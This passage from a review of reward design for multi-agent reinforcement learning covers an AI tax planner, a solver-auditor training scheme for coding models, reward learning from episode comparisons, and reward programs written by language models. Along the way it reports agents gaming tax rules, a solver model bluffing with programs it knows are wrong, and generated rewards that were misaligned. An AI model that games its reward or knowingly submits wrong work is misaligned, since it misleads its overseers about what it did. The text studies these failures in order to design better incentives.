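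One test measured welfare as equality multiplied by productivity. With four agents, the planner scored 12% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and with ten agents it scored 8.6% higher. In a simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner's taxes closely matched the formula's.

High earners learned to reduce their taxes by shifting income between years. As a simplified example, suppose the tax is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 160 in each of two years pays 128 in total, while one that earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 80. This works because the rate falls at high incomes, as it did in the planner's schedule. Zheng and colleagues did not observe this income shifting under a version of US federal tax, where rates only rise with income.

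The planner can respond to this tax gaming because the gaming affects measured welfare, and the planner's taxes still raised the most revenue. But it has no incentive to respond to anything the welfare formula omits, such as hours worked. The formula multiplies equality by productivity, so doubling equality exactly offsets halving output. Someone had to choose that exchange rate, even though no weight appears in the formula.

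The ranking of the taxes depended on the welfare formula. The Saez tax always scored higher than the US tax when welfare was an average of utilities weighted towards the poor, but the US tax often scored higher when welfare was equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the rankings assume people can't respond in ways missing from the simulation. The simulated agents, for example, could not hide income.

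### A principal who values outcomes

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies outer-loop search to two language models. A solver writes a program or abstains, and an auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass. The "principal", the person or organisation overseeing the training, assigns a value to each outcome. The agents' rewards are separate numbers, which the outer loop chooses for their effect on this value.

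Their simplified theory shows why the two sets of numbers should differ. Suppose a solver gains 0.5 by bluffing and loses 1 if an audit catches it. An auditor gains 1 for catching a bluff, and loses 0.6 for a false alarm and 0.2 for every audit. In equilibrium, the auditor checks half the time, which makes the solver indifferent between honesty and bluffing. The solver is honest half the time, which makes the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking. If the designer doubles the solver's penalty, the auditor checks only a quarter of the time and the solver is as honest as before. Removing the auditor's false-alarm penalty instead makes the solver honest 80% of the time.

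Training may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picks one of eight reward profiles, trains the solver and then the auditor with it, and measures the principal's value on problems kept out of training. The controller favours profiles that have done well but keeps trying those whose effect is still uncertain. It gives older measurements less weight because a profile's effect changes as the agents learn.

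With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% with either of two fixed rewards, and at 62% when the solver trained alone. Each method had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver again submitted fewer wrong programs (57%, compared with 84% under one of the fixed rewards). But the principal's value was lower than for that fixed reward, for the solver trained alone, and even for the original model. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver abstained too often for the new problems, and suggest recalibrating the principal's values. These are the values, apart from a 0 for unfinished answers:

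| Outcome | Principal's value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, bug caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, bug missed | −1.0 |

Agarwal and colleagues want abstaining to be better than a wrong attempt, but the table doesn't ensure this. If the auditor catches a share c of wrong programs, a wrong program is worth 1.5c − 1 to the principal on average, which is more than abstaining when c is above about 0.73. Above that point, the principal's value is higher if the solver submits programs it knows are wrong. The designer no longer sets the agents' weights by hand but now sets the principal's, and optimisation can exploit errors in those too.

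### Learning from judgements of whole episodes

People may find it easier to judge a whole episode than to write a formula for outcomes. Caftory and colleagues' method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), turns such judgements into rewards for individual agents. They tested it with five agents in the Harvest game.

The agents play episodes, and a judge says which of two episodes was better. All agents share one reward model, a neural network r̂(o, a) that takes a single agent's observation o and action a and predicts a reward. For two episodes x and y, let s_x and s_y be the sums of the predicted rewards. The predicted probability that x is better is

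P(x ≻ y) = exp(s_x) / (exp(s_x) + exp(s_y)).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = Σ δ × BCE(μ, P(x ≻ y)),

where μ is 1 if the judge preferred x and 0 otherwise. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln P when the judge preferred x and −ln(1 − P) when the judge preferred y. The weight δ is larger for pairs that differ more. If s_x exceeds s_y by 1, for example, P is 0.73. The loss before weighting is then 0.31 if the judge agrees and 1.31 if not. Each agent meanwhile trains on its own predicted rewards, and the cycle repeats.

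In the joint-episode version, the sums cover all the agents. In the local-trajectory version, the network compares single agents' records, and each record gets the label given to its whole episode. An agent that takes the last apples while four others hold back is therefore labelled "better" if its episode was labelled "better". Caftory and colleagues suggest this did little harm in their experiment because the agents behaved similarly.

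Over five runs, agents trained with either version recovered from over-harvesting, while agents rewarded for their own apples never did under the same learning algorithm. The joint-episode model learned, without being programmed to, to predict a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. The local-trajectory model showed no such difference, yet its agents did about as well, so it isn't clear what in its rewards helped them. A comparison with a team reward, which expresses efficiency directly, would have been a harder test.

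When the judge compared efficiency alone, equality declined in the local-trajectory version, so Caftory and colleagues had it compare efficiency multiplied by equality. Over-harvesting was at first worse than before, but equality ended high in both versions. For every pair of metrics they tried, adding the second metric improved it without lowering efficiency. The designer still has to notice which metric is missing, and the product sets a fixed exchange rate between the two metrics, as it did for the tax planner.

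The evidence covers only one game, and the judgements came from a program that calculated the metric and always preferred the higher value. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can pass on an objective already written down, but not how well the method works with people, who may disagree, get tired or judge an episode by its last few seconds. Caftory and colleagues also warn that a verdict on a whole episode carries little information about a rare action with large consequences. In a warehouse, one dangerous manoeuvre in an otherwise excellent shift might barely affect the learned reward.

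### Rewards written by language models

Su and colleagues argue that manual reward engineering is becoming obsolete, because people can describe what they want in words and a language model can turn the description into reward code. Their main evidence is Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks and revise them after seeing training results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. In CARD, another system they cite, the language model also judges the resulting behaviour.

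Most of this evidence concerns single agents, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. They propose five experiments to test their argument about groups of agents but ran none. They also acknowledge that a model can write plausible but unsafe rewards, that frequent revisions can destabilise learning, and that "agents should cooperate" can mean many things. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such systems often need human feedback or extensive search, so they may save less labour than they seem to.

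In one of the proposed experiments, the designer announces halfway through training that "safety is now paramount", and the correct new reward is 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. Nothing in the announcement implies 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.95. The language model would have to guess the weights, though its guess might be better than the designer's.

Tests with several agents began to appear in 2025. *LERO* (2025) combined rewards generated by a language model with improved observations, and noted that little research had used language models for credit assignment within a team. *LAMARL* (2025) generated both rewards and starting policies for cooperating robots. Both methods changed more than the reward, so it is hard to tell how much the rewards contributed.

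Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, changed only the reward. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups for 20 points each. In each of two rounds, a language model wrote four reward programs, and the researchers trained new agents on each. They picked the best by points from deliveries alone, so a program couldn't win by giving out generous bonuses. The average scores were:

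| Kitchen | Points for deliveries only | Best reward program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

The gains are large, but the baseline had no intermediate rewards, so the table shows that shaping helps, not that a language model shapes rewards better than a person. Urgun and Gungor also warn of "incentive drift", in which generated rewards lead teammates to compete. They gave the language model measurements of how evenly each program divided its bonuses, but didn't use them to choose the winning program.

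A later study has a stronger baseline. Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, had GPT-6.1 Sol develop one reward program on three scenarios and then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on scenarios withheld from the model. The baseline was each game's built-in shaping. In two unseen kitchens, the new reward raised scores by 58% and 53%. In a combat game, the percentages of battles won were:

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units on each side |
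|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3 | 74.6 |
| Eureka-style revision | 87.6 | 70.8 |
| Fixed training reports | 91.2 | 77.1 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 |

In GARDEN, the language model could read the code, analyse recorded games and run trial training. In one trial, agents trained with its first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 battles. After studying the recordings, the model removed a penalty for each unit's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. Agents trained with the new version won 238. The language model's first reward was therefore also badly misaligned, and the model found the error only because it could train agents and examine the results.

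Each result averages ten training runs, but Urgun ran only one search per method. GARDEN used 155 calls to the language model where the alternatives used 18, so the extra computation may explain some of its lead. In the kitchens, the built-in shaping might have done better if it had faded during training, as it does in the game library's standard setup. The Eureka-style reward did worse than the built-in one in the random battles, so a generated reward isn't always an improvement.

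This method still uses hand-set numbers. The program's output has a fixed weight of 0.1 in the kitchens and 0.01 in combat. The selection rule averages the improvement over the three development scenarios, so a program that doubles the score in one and lowers it by 20% in the other two (an average gain of 20%) beats one that gains 15% in all three. The rule also still measures improvement by the game's own score. If a warehouse chose its reward programs by parcels delivered, nothing would lead the language model to account for injuries to people's ankles unless someone had mentioned them.

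### What the designer still has to know

| Method | What the designer must supply | Where the proxy problem returns |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The situations the weights were written for, a list of possible rewards, and how reliable the designer is | The true reward may not be on the list |
| Outer-loop search | A measurable outcome, the weights or profiles to search over, and a realistic simulation | Agents improve the measured outcome at the expense of what it omits |
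| Learning from episodes | Someone or something that can tell which of two episodes is better | The judge overlooks rare harms or an omitted goal |
| Language-model writing | A description, access to the code and training results, and a score for choosing the winner | The description is vague or the score is incomplete |

The remedies from earlier sections require other knowledge. Early stopping requires a limit on the proxy's error, robust optimisation a range of possible rewards, and difference rewards the group objective. Gating requires a priority reward, and annealing requires a list of the temporary bonuses.

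For the warehouse, the choice of method depends mostly on what the designer can measure. If records of late orders, breakages and injuries are reliable, outer-loop search or a language model can use them to choose the reward, though GARDEN's search took up to 30 full training runs for each game. If the records are poor but a supervisor can recognise a good shift, learning from comparisons is more promising, though the multi-agent evidence for it doesn't yet include a human judge. Inverse reward design could make a robot cautious when it has to work in a new building before anyone can measure or judge its performance, but somebody would first have to work out how to do the inference for a fleet of separate learners.
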